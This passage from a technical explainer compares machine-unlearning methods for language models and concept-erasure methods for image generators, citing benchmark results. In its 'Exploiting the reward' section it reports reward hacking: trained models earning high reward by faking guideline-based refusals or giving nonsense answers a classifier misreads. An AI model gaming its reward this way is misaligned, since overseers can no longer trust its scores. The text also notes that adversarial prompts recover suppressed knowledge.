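The company could also keep DPO's preferred answer and make it a refusal, so that each training pair has "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the chatbot's usual answer about the woman as the rejected one. The problem is that the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, which is the difference between their log ratios (log ρ).

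Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.60 to the name of the woman's employer and one in a million to the refusal "I don't know." After tuning, it outputs the refusal 90% of the time and otherwise answers as before, so the employer's name has probability 0.06. The refusal's log ratio has risen by 13.7 and the name's has fallen by 2.3. The difference between them is 16, and the refusal accounts for about 86% of it. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.18.

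The tuned model has learned when to refuse, but when it doesn't refuse, it still names the employer 60% of the time. Further DPO training puts little pressure on the model to change this, because DPO's gradient has fallen to about a third of its initial strength. On the same model, NPO would still be lowering the probability of the employer's name at 89% of full strength.

DPO can also fail by making the preferred answer, here the refusal, less likely. Suppose the refusal's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and that of the employer's name falls from 0.60 to 0.006. The margin still improves because the name's probability has fallen by a larger factor. The total probability of the remaining answers rises from 0.30 to 0.944, and those answers might include the woman's profession or her employer's address. Razin and colleagues (2024) call this shift of probability away from the preferred answer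 likelihood displacement.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to prefer "I don't know" also tended to give that answer to commonsense questions. None of these models passed the forget-quality test when forgetting 10% of the authors. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, searched more widely for good training settings and got a forget quality of 0.37 with the same kind of method.

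That pass is limited evidence of unlearning, because forget quality uses the probabilities of sentences chosen in advance, not the text the model writes. Mekala and colleagues therefore added a test that compares the readability scores of the model's written answers with those of the retrained model's answers. The refusal-trained model failed this test, with a p-value reported as 0.0.

### Repairing NPO

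NPO has the same readability problem because its loss doesn't specify a replacement for the old answer. Mekala and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check whether answers about the forgotten authors made sense and fit the question. After a model was trained with NPO to forget 10% of the authors, only 20% of its answers about them passed.

AltPO uses DPO with plausible false answers as the preferred ones. The original model writes these answers. Given a question and its true answer, it generates five alternatives that change the facts. With AltPO, 86% of the answers about forgotten authors made sense. Forget quality was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for NPO, and utility stayed at 0.62.

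AltPO still has to lower the probability of the true answer. When Mekala and colleagues trained only on the false answers, forget quality stayed close to zero, so the model had learned new answers without losing its preference for the old ones. Forget quality also depended on the number of alternative answers. It was 0.06 with one, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten.

The invented answers are harmless on TOFU because its authors are fictional. In the woman's case, the company would be training its chatbot to give false employers and perhaps false illnesses for her. Mekala and colleagues use several alternative answers, partly to keep the model from becoming confident in any one of them, and suggest filtering out answers the model is unsure of. They leave open whether an unlearned model should refuse or guess.

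NPO's use of the reference model causes another problem. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO measures progress only by how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value. If one answer starts at 0.9 and another at 0.0001, and both become a thousand times less probable, NPO gives them the same weight, even though the model hardly ever produced the second answer to begin with. Every weight is 1 at the start of training, so NPO initially behaves just like gradient ascent.

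SimNPO, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, removes the reference model and divides by the answer's length |y|:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right)\right],\qquad w'=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}$$

The weight w′ now depends on the average probability of the answer's tokens and on the answer's length. With β = 1, a ten-token answer gets a weight of 0.095 if each token has probability 0.9, and 0.033 if each has probability 0.2. A 40-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 gets 0.024. SimNPO therefore gives the most weight to short answers with high token probabilities, which Fan and colleagues found were forgotten least under NPO. When they used NPO to make a model forget 5% of the TOFU authors, forget quality was 0.58 on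 the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half.

Over all the answers, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO 0.79, with almost the same utility. Fan and colleagues also used MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and *Harry Potter* books. After unlearning the books, the SimNPO model scored 0 on questions about them, while a model retrained without them scored 28.9. A score of 0 shows good suppression, but someone could also tell from it that the model was once trained on the books.

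Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, agree that NPO lacks a positive signal, but think that writing good alternatives takes too much knowledge of the subject. They avoid it by working on one token at a time. There are endless possible answers to a question, but the vocabulary from which a model picks its next token is finite. Their method, DiPO, takes the model's own next-token distribution and makes two altered copies. In the preferred copy π_w the model's most confident choices are weaker, and in the rejected copy π_l they are stronger. Training then moves the model towards π_w and away from π_l:

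$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[D(\pi_l\|p_\theta)-D(\pi_w\|p_\theta)\big]-\beta\big[D(\pi_l\|p_{\text{ref}})-D(\pi_w\|p_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big]$$

D is the KL divergence summed over the tokens of the forgotten answer. As in DPO, only the change relative to the reference model matters.

On TOFU's 10% task, Qin and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.86 for DiPO, against 0.45 for the best competing method. One of their examples is less convincing. It concerns a forgotten author who writes in English. The NPO model still said she writes in English, and they label its answer as insufficient unlearning. The DiPO model said that her earlier works were in English and her newest ones in Chinese. They don't label this answer as insufficient, although it still reveals that she has written in English.

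### When the reasoning gives the answer away

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A chatbot that does this could refuse to name the woman's employer in its answer after naming it several times in its reasoning. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) extends preference-tuning to the reasoning.

CiPO first has the model generate a false answer, then reasoning that leads to it without using the fact to be forgotten. This text is the preferred example throughout training. For the rejected example, the model answers the question again in every round, so training targets its current output. The loss compares the two examples by average log probability per token. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out a reference model because it would still contain the fact.

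The tests of CiPO used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and 260 questions about private details of real public figures that the model had memorised. The model was supposed to forget the answers to half of the questions. Another language model judged its answers and how much its reasoning leaked.

| Method | Correct, questions to forget | Leakage in reasoning | Correct, questions to keep |
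|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.37 | no reasoning left | 0.23 |
| Refusal in the answer only | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Refusal in reasoning and answer | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| CiPO | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Training the model to refuse only in its final answer almost eliminated correct answers, but its reasoning still revealed most of the information it had leaked before. The model also refused most of the questions it should have answered. NPO destroyed the model's ability to reason. On a version of TOFU for reasoning models, NPO and the refusal methods all reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems to zero, while CiPO kept it between 56% and 61%, down from 62%.

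CiPO does the least damage, but contrary to the paper's abstract, it doesn't remove the knowledge completely. The model still answered about a third of the questions correctly. It might have guessed some of those answers, but Li and colleagues had no retrained model for this test, so we don't know how many.

### How the methods compare in 2026

Each of these papers reports that its method beats NPO, but their results for NPO differ widely. For the same Llama 2 model and the same task of forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors, Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO, and Mekala and colleagues report 0.24. Both values count as a pass, so a lead of a few tenths on this measure is weak evidence that one method is better.

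*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reran many of the methods in one software framework, with five runs each. The paper also promotes its own method, and it uses the framework's standard versions of most competing methods. The table gives its results for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors with a small Llama 3.2 model. Overlap measures how much of the forgotten answer's wording appears in the model's output. The combined score is the harmonic mean of utility, one minus the probability and one minus the overlap.

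| Method | Utility | Probability of forgotten answer | Overlap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.590 |
| SimNPO | 0.597 | 0.842 | 0.734 | 0.255 |
| RMU | 0.572 | 0.106 | 0.322 | 0.691 |
| PDU | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.797 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

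SimNPO barely forgot anything here, although it had looked almost perfect in Fan and colleagues' experiments. It also failed on MUSE's news articles, scoring 0.628 on questions about the forgotten articles. Fan and colleagues had measured 0.629 for a model that had unlearned nothing and 0.448 after SimNPO. Yet on the *Harry Potter* books, SimNPO was the best of the older methods in the new comparison too. Its results probably depend heavily on the training settings, which are hard for a company to tune without a retrained model to compare against.

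The two methods at the top, PDU and BLADE, don't use a preference loss. Both treat good performance on the retain set as a constraint. BLADE makes the model more uncertain about each token of the text to be forgotten until the uncertainty reaches a fixed level, where the gradient becomes exactly zero, whereas NPO's gradient only gets smaller. BLADE also gives the retain set more weight whenever performance on it falls below the limit, and lowers that weight only slowly.

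The combined score gives more credit for suppressing answers than for resembling a retrained model. BLADE scores 0.803 and the retrained model 0.677, because a model never trained on the authors still makes plausible guesses that share words with the true answers. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the forgotten text, comes closest to the retrained model on probability and overlap. On these figures, a company that wanted its chatbot to behave as if it had never read the woman's pages would prefer RMU.

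Repeated requests are also difficult to handle, and other people will complain after the woman does. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested PDU and BLADE on forgetting four sets of news articles, one after another. PDU scored higher after the first set, but its score fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after the second. BLADE stayed above 0.52 through all four.

BLADE gets some of this stability by leaving the original weights unchanged and training only small adapters attached to them. The adapters have about 0.2% as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count it as a practical benefit that developers can switch off the adapters to restore the original model. But to argue that the woman's data was gone, the company would at least have to merge the adapters into the weights and delete the original model.

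## Rewarding the model for leaving something out

Most of the methods in the previous section train on texts prepared in advance. The company could instead ask its chatbot about the woman and reward the answers that leave out the unwanted facts. This works like the last step of RLHF, except that a program or another language model scores the answers, instead of a reward model trained on human comparisons.

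### Comparing answers within a group

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. GRPO then computes the answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

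$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

G is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. For each token, the quantity to maximise is

$$\min\!\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta K$$

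Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer, and K estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% brings no further gain until the model generates a new group of answers.

Suppose the chatbot generates four answers to the question of where the woman works. The first names her employer, the second describes it as the largest hospital in her town, the third refuses to answer, and the fourth gives general advice about finding work. A program gives a reward of 0 to any answer that contains the employer's name and 1 to the rest. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first answer has an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others has +0.58. Training therefore reinforces the description of the hospital as much as the refusal,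 although anyone who knows the town can work out the employer from it. If all four answers had named the employer, every advantage would be zero and the rewards would have provided no training signal.

### Rewarding refusals

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for refusing questions about the target and answering similar questions about other people. It first fine-tunes the model on refusals that mention the target, such as "I don't know the answer about Stephen King". In the reinforcement learning that follows, half of the reward for a question about King depends on whether the answer matches a refusal pattern, and half on whether it mentions him. The model is also trained on "boundary queries", which GPT-4o mini writes by replacing King with someone else, such as J.K. Rowling. For these, half of the reward depends on not refusing and half on sharing enough wording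 with a reference answer.

The tests used RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark about famous people whom models learned about in their main training, so it is closer to the woman's case than TOFU is. Its forget score measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output, so lower is better. For Llama 3 8B, the first stage reduced the score from 76.9 to 57.1, and GRPO then reduced it to 27.7, compared with 40.3 for NPO. On questions about related subjects that the model should still answer, the score fell from 87.6 to 73.7 with RULE and to 75.1 with NPO.

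The boundary queries are essential. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues replaced them with questions about an unrelated target, the forget score fell to 19.9, but the score on related subjects dropped sharply to 23.6 because the model refused too much.

RULE trains the model to recognise a subject and decline to discuss it, which Yoon and colleagues would call abstention. The scores are consistent with this, since prompts designed to get around unlearning recovered more than twice as much about the target as direct questions did. The score fell from 70.3 to 16.8 on direct questions, but only from 74.7 to 38.3 on those prompts.

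### Penalising forbidden terms

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) presents PURGE, a method that rewards the model for avoiding forbidden terms rather than for refusing to answer. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains no term from a forbidden list and 0 otherwise. To make the list, GPT-4 extracts names and concepts from the model's own answers about the unlearning target, and the researchers check them and keep 50.

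PURGE had a mild effect on Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, RWKU's score for direct questions about the targets fell from 0.523 to 0.422 with PURGE and to 0.257 with NPO. But PURGE barely changed the score on related subjects, which NPO reduced from 0.538 to 0.457. PURGE also needed only about 1/22 as much text about each target as NPO used. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward misses paraphrases, and that they don't know whether PURGE erases the knowledge or only makes it harder to retrieve.

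Their paper also contains a "regret-to-retraining" theorem, which appears to connect PURGE with the retraining standard. Let p_t be the model after t updates, p_R a model retrained on the retain set alone, and ℓ the loss per token. The theorem states that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{p_R}[\ell]\Big)=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

The theorem puts an upper limit on the unlearned model's average extra loss over T updates. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many updates halve it. The theorem assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that the clipping threshold and the weight of the KL penalty stay constant, and that the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The proof also treats each update as an exact step from one probability distribution to another, whereas in practice an update changes a neural network's weights based on a few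 sampled answers.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem limits only the loss. Zaradoukas and colleagues interpret it as showing that PURGE does essentially as well as retraining on the tasks the model should keep. But the original model, which hasn't forgotten anything, usually does well on those tasks too. If ℓ also counts forbidden terms, the theorem implies that the model will eventually produce them about as rarely as a retrained one, but a filter could achieve that too.

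Zaradoukas and colleagues say they can't test the theorem because they can't train a language model from scratch. TOFU comes with a retrained model, though, so their experiments on it allow a rough comparison. The original model, the PURGE model and the retrained model did about equally well on what they should know, with utility scores of 0.599, 0.599 and 0.591. But PURGE clearly failed the test of forgetting. It raised forget quality from about 10⁻²² to 10⁻¹⁹, still far below the pass mark of 0.05. The seven other methods compared also failed.

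### Four rewards, four kinds of behaviour

RULE and PURGE reward different behaviour, but they also use different models and training settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) varied the reward and held everything else fixed. They used GRPO to suppress knowledge of ten people from RWKU, including Bruce Lee, Karl Marx and Serena Williams, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They wanted the model to give useful information about the broader topic without revealing anything specific to the person.

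The lexical reward is 1 if the answer contains no term from PURGE's forbidden lists and 0 otherwise. The anti-refusal reward is also 0 for answers with a forbidden term. Other answers get 0.4 plus up to 0.6, with more for answers that a separate classifier rates as less like a refusal. The rubric reward is 0 for refusals, and a language model grades the other answers from 0 for revealing specific information about the person to 1 for giving useful information about the broader topic. The refusal reward, included as a contrast, is the classifier's probability that the answer is a refusal.

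Applied to the four answers about the woman's employer, and assuming the classifier and the grader make no mistakes, these rewards give the following advantages:

| Answer | Lexical | Anti-refusal | Rubric | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the employer | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Describes the employer | +0.58 | +0.94 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Refuses | +0.58 | −0.47 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Gives general job advice | +0.58 | +0.94 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

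Only the rubric reward singles out the general answer. The anti-refusal reward reinforces the description of the hospital more strongly than the lexical reward does, because it penalises the competing refusal.

After training, Balbastre and colleagues asked each model 60 new questions about its target, using greedy decoding. They labelled the answers with a different language model from the one used for the rubric reward. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of answers that revealed specific information about the person, and the second is the percentage that gave useful information about the broader topic. The last two columns are for the 3B model only. All figures are medians over the ten people, for models that had a short round of supervised training before GRPO.

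| Reward | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Refused or avoided the topic | Change in RWKU forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 2.5 / 5.8 | 0.8 / 1.7 | 32.5 / 60.0 | 50.0 / 95.8 | 73.3% | −0.316 |
| Anti-refusal | 57.5 / 90.8 | 30.8 / 97.5 | 45.0 / 95.0 | 36.7 / 97.5 | 32.5% | −0.217 |
| Rubric | 0.8 / 98.3 | 3.3 / 99.2 | 1.7 / 98.3 | 1.7 / 98.3 | 82.5% | −0.218 |
| Refusal | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 6.7 | 6.7 / 9.2 | 100% | −0.261 |

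Before any training, the models revealed specific information in practically every answer. All four rewards lowered the 3B model's RWKU score, but the score alone did not show how the model behaved. The lexical reward lowered it the most, yet the model still revealed information in about a third of its answers. The anti-refusal and rubric rewards lowered it by almost the same amount, although one model leaked in 45% of its answers and the other in 1.7%. In the 7B model, the refusal reward cut leakage from 100% to 6.7% but lowered the RWKU score by only 0.036.

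The lexical reward also led to different behaviour in different models. The two smallest models refused or avoided almost every question, since an answer with no information contains no forbidden terms. The 7B model usually gave a substantial answer, and half of its answers revealed some of what it was supposed to leave out.

One answer can be labelled both as refusing or avoiding the topic and as giving useful information, which is why the rubric model could score 82.5% on the first and 98.3% on the second. When asked which martial art Bruce Lee created, a 7B model trained with the rubric reward discussed taekwondo and martial-arts films in general. This answer avoids the question but counts as useful information about the broader topic. Balbastre and colleagues note that it is generic and contains questionable details. At 3B, only 1.7% of the rubric model's answers directly helped with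 the question asked. If someone asked the company's chatbot where the woman works, "I don't know" would probably be a better answer than a paragraph about the job market.

### Exploiting the reward

Some models earned high rewards without doing what the researchers intended, which is known as reward hacking. When Balbastre and colleagues asked a 1.5B model trained with the anti-refusal reward about Karl Marx, it apologised and explained at length that its guidelines kept it from discussing political subjects. The classifier failed to recognise this as a refusal. A 7B model trained with the refusal reward answered a detailed question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative." The same classifier mistook this for a refusal, so the answer earned a high reward.

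The rubric reward is harder to exploit by omitting a word or using a standard phrase, but it depends on the grader's judgement. A grader for the woman's case would also have to know what counts as revealing her illness or employer, so the company would have to give her data to another model. Balbastre and colleagues used a separate model for the final evaluation so that they weren't measuring success with the same reward used in training. The company should do the same, because a rising reward might only mean that the chatbot's answers exploit a gap in the scoring.

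### A reward can't reinforce an answer the model never gives

GRPO learns from differences between the answers in a group. If a model would give a suitable general answer once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains at least one such answer with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^8\approx 0.008$$

With 32 answers per group, the probability is still only about 3%. In the other groups, GRPO has nothing to reinforce if the rubric reward gives every answer the same score.

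Balbastre and colleagues ran into this limit when they applied GRPO directly to the original models. They stopped a run if at most 5% of the groups in the first pass through the data contained different rewards. With the rubric reward, runs passed this check for five of the ten people at 0.5B, two at 1.5B, one at 3B and none at 7B. The one 3B run that passed still produced a model that revealed information in 98.3% of its answers. The larger models seldom gave anything other than specific answers. In trial runs with the lexical reward at 3B and 7B, larger groups of 16 or 32 answers didn't help.

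Balbastre and colleagues solved this with a supervised warm-up that trained the model to imitate purpose-written general answers. They stopped it once more than 10% of the model's sampled answers earned the full rubric reward. The warm-up alone did not suppress the information, since the 7B model still revealed something in about 98% of its greedy answers. But it gave GRPO some general answers to reinforce, and the rubric reward then reduced leakage to 1.7%. Because the warm-up taught the behaviour that the rubric rewards, it gave the rubric an advantage, and Balbastre and colleagues don't claim that the rubric would do better from a neutral starting point.

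RULE has the same weakness. Without the initial training on refusals, GRPO reduced the forget score only from 76.9 to 71.4, whereas the full method reduced it to 27.7. The limit also exposes a gap in another of PURGE's theorems, under which every update reduces the probability of forbidden terms by at least a fixed fraction. The proof assumes this reduction follows from the zero reward and the clipping. But if every answer in a group contains a forbidden term, all the advantages are zero and the rewards don't lower the probability. Zaradoukas and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models forgot less under PURGE and attributed this to stronger memorisation, but a shortage of answers without forbidden terms may also have contributed.

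In *ASRU*, Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the supervised warm-up with a direct change to the model's internal activations. They developed the method for models that answer questions about images and tested it on a benchmark of invented people with portraits. They averaged the activations in one layer for the people the model should forget, and again for synthetic faces it had never seen. The difference between the averages gives a direction from "known" to "unknown". They then recalculated a single weight matrix to shift activations for the forgotten people in this direction and leave those for other inputs unchanged. GRPO training then rewarded the model for refusing questions about the forgotten people and for answering normally about similar people it should still know.

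On Qwen3-VL-8B, the activation change and GRPO together reduced the overlap with the correct answers about the forgotten people from 0.600 to 0.398. The activation change alone reduced it only to 0.577, and GRPO alone only to 0.553. Overlap for the people the model should remember fell only from 0.570 to 0.540, but it fell to 0.227 without the questions about similar people.

ASRU's first stage has a more suitable target than most refusal training, because it is designed to make a forgotten face look unfamiliar to the model. But it changes only one matrix and leaves the earlier layers, which process the face, unchanged. Guang and colleagues also show that the activations for forgotten and retained people, which originally overlapped, form more distinct clusters after training. They present this as a clearer boundary, but it could equally mean that the model now recognises the people it should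 refuse to discuss, as the unlearned models did in the experiment with invented authors that *SoK* describes.

### Rewarding individual tokens

RULE and PURGE give one reward to a whole answer, so every word in it receives the same credit or blame. In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the last word contains the fact to be forgotten. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget: Reinforcement Unlearning of Knowledge Associations*, therefore reward individual tokens. Their method, KARU, starts from the KL divergence between the model's next-token distribution and that of a retrained model. The gradient of this divergence has the same form as a reinforcement-learning update in which token v has the reward

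$$r^*(v)=-\log\frac{p_\theta(v\mid z)}{p_R(v\mid z)}$$

where z is the text so far. If the model gives "Carrie" a probability of 0.9 and a retrained model would give it 0.01, the reward is about −4.5. Because the company doesn't have a retrained model, KARU keeps only the sign. On questions about the target, tokens that carry the knowledge get −1 and tokens that express a refusal get +1. On questions the model should still answer, the signs are reversed.

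KARU also spreads the model's probability more evenly over possible next tokens wherever the forgotten fact would appear. This is meant to keep the model from becoming confident in a closely related answer instead. To limit side effects, training draws more often on retained questions that the model represents similarly to the forgotten ones, since unlearning harms its answers to those most.

Xu and colleagues added these components to RULE one at a time, using Llama 3 8B and GRPO. Token rewards lowered the RWKU forget score from 32.5 to 25.6, and the more even probabilities lowered it to 22.1 but also reduced the score on retained questions from 70.4 to 65.3. Sampling the vulnerable questions more often raised the retained score to 71.1, with a forget score of 22.6. The final model scored 11.2 on direct questions about the target and 34.0 on adversarial ones, so more precise rewards didn't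 close the gap between the two that RULE had left.

The same experiments weaken the case for RULE. In this rerun, NPO had a forget score of 31.5 and a retained score of 72.1, both slightly better than RULE's 32.5 and 71.9. In RULE's own paper, NPO had done much worse than RULE at forgetting.

KARU uses a program that recognises names to find the tokens that carry knowledge. This works for the title of a novel or the name of an employer, but the woman's illness might appear as a description of symptoms, which the program could miss.

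### Does staying close to the original model protect the unwanted knowledge?

GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that on-policy training tends to keep the model close to where it started, which helps preserve its other skills. This would help the company, whose chatbot still has to answer other questions. But it might also preserve the knowledge the company wants to remove.

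PURGE offers a way to put numbers on this. Zaradoukas and colleagues use a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between two models:

$$|\Delta u|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The PURGE paper reports a divergence of about 0.05 from the original model, which gives a limit of about 0.16, and concludes that PURGE can do only limited damage to useful skills. However, the same inequality also limits how much PURGE can reduce the chance of revealing a secret. If the divergence on questions about the woman were 0.05, the probability that the chatbot names her employer could fall from 0.60 to 0.44 at best. PURGE estimates the divergence token by token. If the 0.05 is an average per token, the divergence for a whole answer is larger, and both limits are looser.

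A model can also lose a particular fact while staying close to the original on average. In the earlier example, dropping a biography that the chatbot recited in nine of ten answers gave a divergence of 2.3. If only one question in a thousand is about the woman, that adds 0.0023 to the average divergence over all questions.

GRPO gives a stronger reason for doubt because it can penalise a leak only if the leak appears in a sampled answer. Once the chatbot names the employer in only 1% of its answers, about 92% of groups of eight contain no leak. With a lexical reward, all the answers in such a group score the same, so the group has no effect beyond the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the reference model. Training therefore does less to suppress the unwanted answer as it becomes rare, whether or not the model has lost the knowledge behind it. NPO, by contrast, trains on the unwanted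 text, so it can keep lowering that text's probability after the model has stopped producing it.

This suggests that the property that protects other skills also protects the unwanted knowledge, but that is an inference from how the training works. Shenfeld and colleagues looked at skills that developers want to keep. A proper test would have to check whether the knowledge is still in the weights, and Balbastre and colleagues say their results don't rule out relearning or stronger attempts at extraction.

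PURGE's results on TOFU are consistent with the inference. The truth ratio, which compares correct with false answers, was 0.475 before unlearning and 0.627 in the retrained model. PURGE raised it to 0.484, closing about 6% of the gap, while NPO closed about 41%. Some other methods that train on fixed texts did no better than PURGE, so on-policy training can't be the only explanation. Still, PURGE left the model's preference for the true answers almost unchanged.

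## Removing a concept from an image generator

Suppose the company adds an image generator to its chatbot. Some users complain that it draws naked people they didn't ask for, and a painter complains that it imitates her style whenever a prompt contains her name. As with text, the company can steer the generator while it runs or change its weights. The two approaches are closely connected for images because one popular method changes the weights by training the model to predict what a steering formula would produce.

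### How a diffusion model draws

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level t rises. The model receives the mixture and a caption c and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared distance between this prediction, ε_θ(x_t,c), and the true noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise that the model predicts, often for about 50 steps. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of the experiments below, works on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

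The predicted noise also carries information about probability. Up to a scale factor, it points in the direction in which the noisy picture becomes less probable, so subtracting it makes the picture more like the training data. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, used this to strengthen the influence of the caption without a separate classifier. They trained a model to predict noise both with a caption and without one, and then combined the two predictions:

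$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+\omega\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

With ω = 1, this is the prediction for the caption. Larger values exaggerate the caption's effect, which improves picture quality but reduces variety. A common value for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets matches the gradient of log p(c|x_t) except in sign and scale, so ω is the guidance strength that corresponds to 1/β in the formula shared with RLHF.

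### Steering away from a concept

The simplest way to avoid generating nudity is a negative prompt. The program replaces the prediction without a caption with the prediction for the caption "nudity", so guidance moves the picture towards the user's caption and away from nudity.

A picture in progress consists of thousands of numbers, and the model predicts the noise in each. Suppose that for one number it predicts 0.2 without a caption, 0.3 with the user's caption and 0.5 with "nudity". Ordinary guidance with ω = 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. Using "nudity" as the negative prompt gives 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −1.0. The user's caption and "nudity" both raise the prediction above 0.2, so ordinary guidance raises it further, while the negative prompt pushes it below 0.2.

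A negative prompt affects every part of every picture, including harmless ones. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, proposed a more selective formula:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+\omega\Big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,h)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here h is a description of the unwanted content, in this paper a list of 20 terms such as "violence" and "nudity". The multiplier μ is zero for any number where the prediction for the caption exceeds the prediction for h by at least a set threshold, so the formula does not change those numbers. In all but the strongest setting, the correction starts a few steps late, after the model has laid out the picture.

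To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts, known as I2P, that people had written for Stable Diffusion. Only 1.5% of the prompts had toxic wording, so a list of forbidden words would have caught few of them. Two automatic classifiers flagged 39% of Stable Diffusion's pictures as inappropriate. A negative prompt reduced this to 18%. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to between 29% and 9%, depending on the setting, and 9% is roughly the share of harmless pictures that the classifiers flag by mistake. Only the two strongest of its four settings suppressed more than the negative prompt did, although Schramowski and colleagues conclude that their method does so in general.

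Both methods need a model that has learned what nudity looks like, because they use the model's own predictions to find the direction to avoid. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data. They also point out that someone could reverse the direction and get a model that produces mainly inappropriate pictures.

### Turning guidance into a change of weights

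Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted a model that developers could publish safely. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), aims to make pictures less probable the more strongly the original model associates them with the unwanted concept c:

$$p_\theta(x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

This is again the shared formula, with −log p(c|x) as the reward and η in place of 1/β. Taking the gradient of its logarithm and converting the result into noise predictions gives a target for training. *FlowErase-RL*, a 2026 paper on newer generators, writes the resulting loss in full, as follows (*FlowErase-RL* (2026)):

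$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\big(\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)]\big)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

In each training step, the model being trained partly generates an image from the prompt "nudity". A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and these two predictions determine the training target. The developers supply only the word, and training takes 1,000 steps with one image each.

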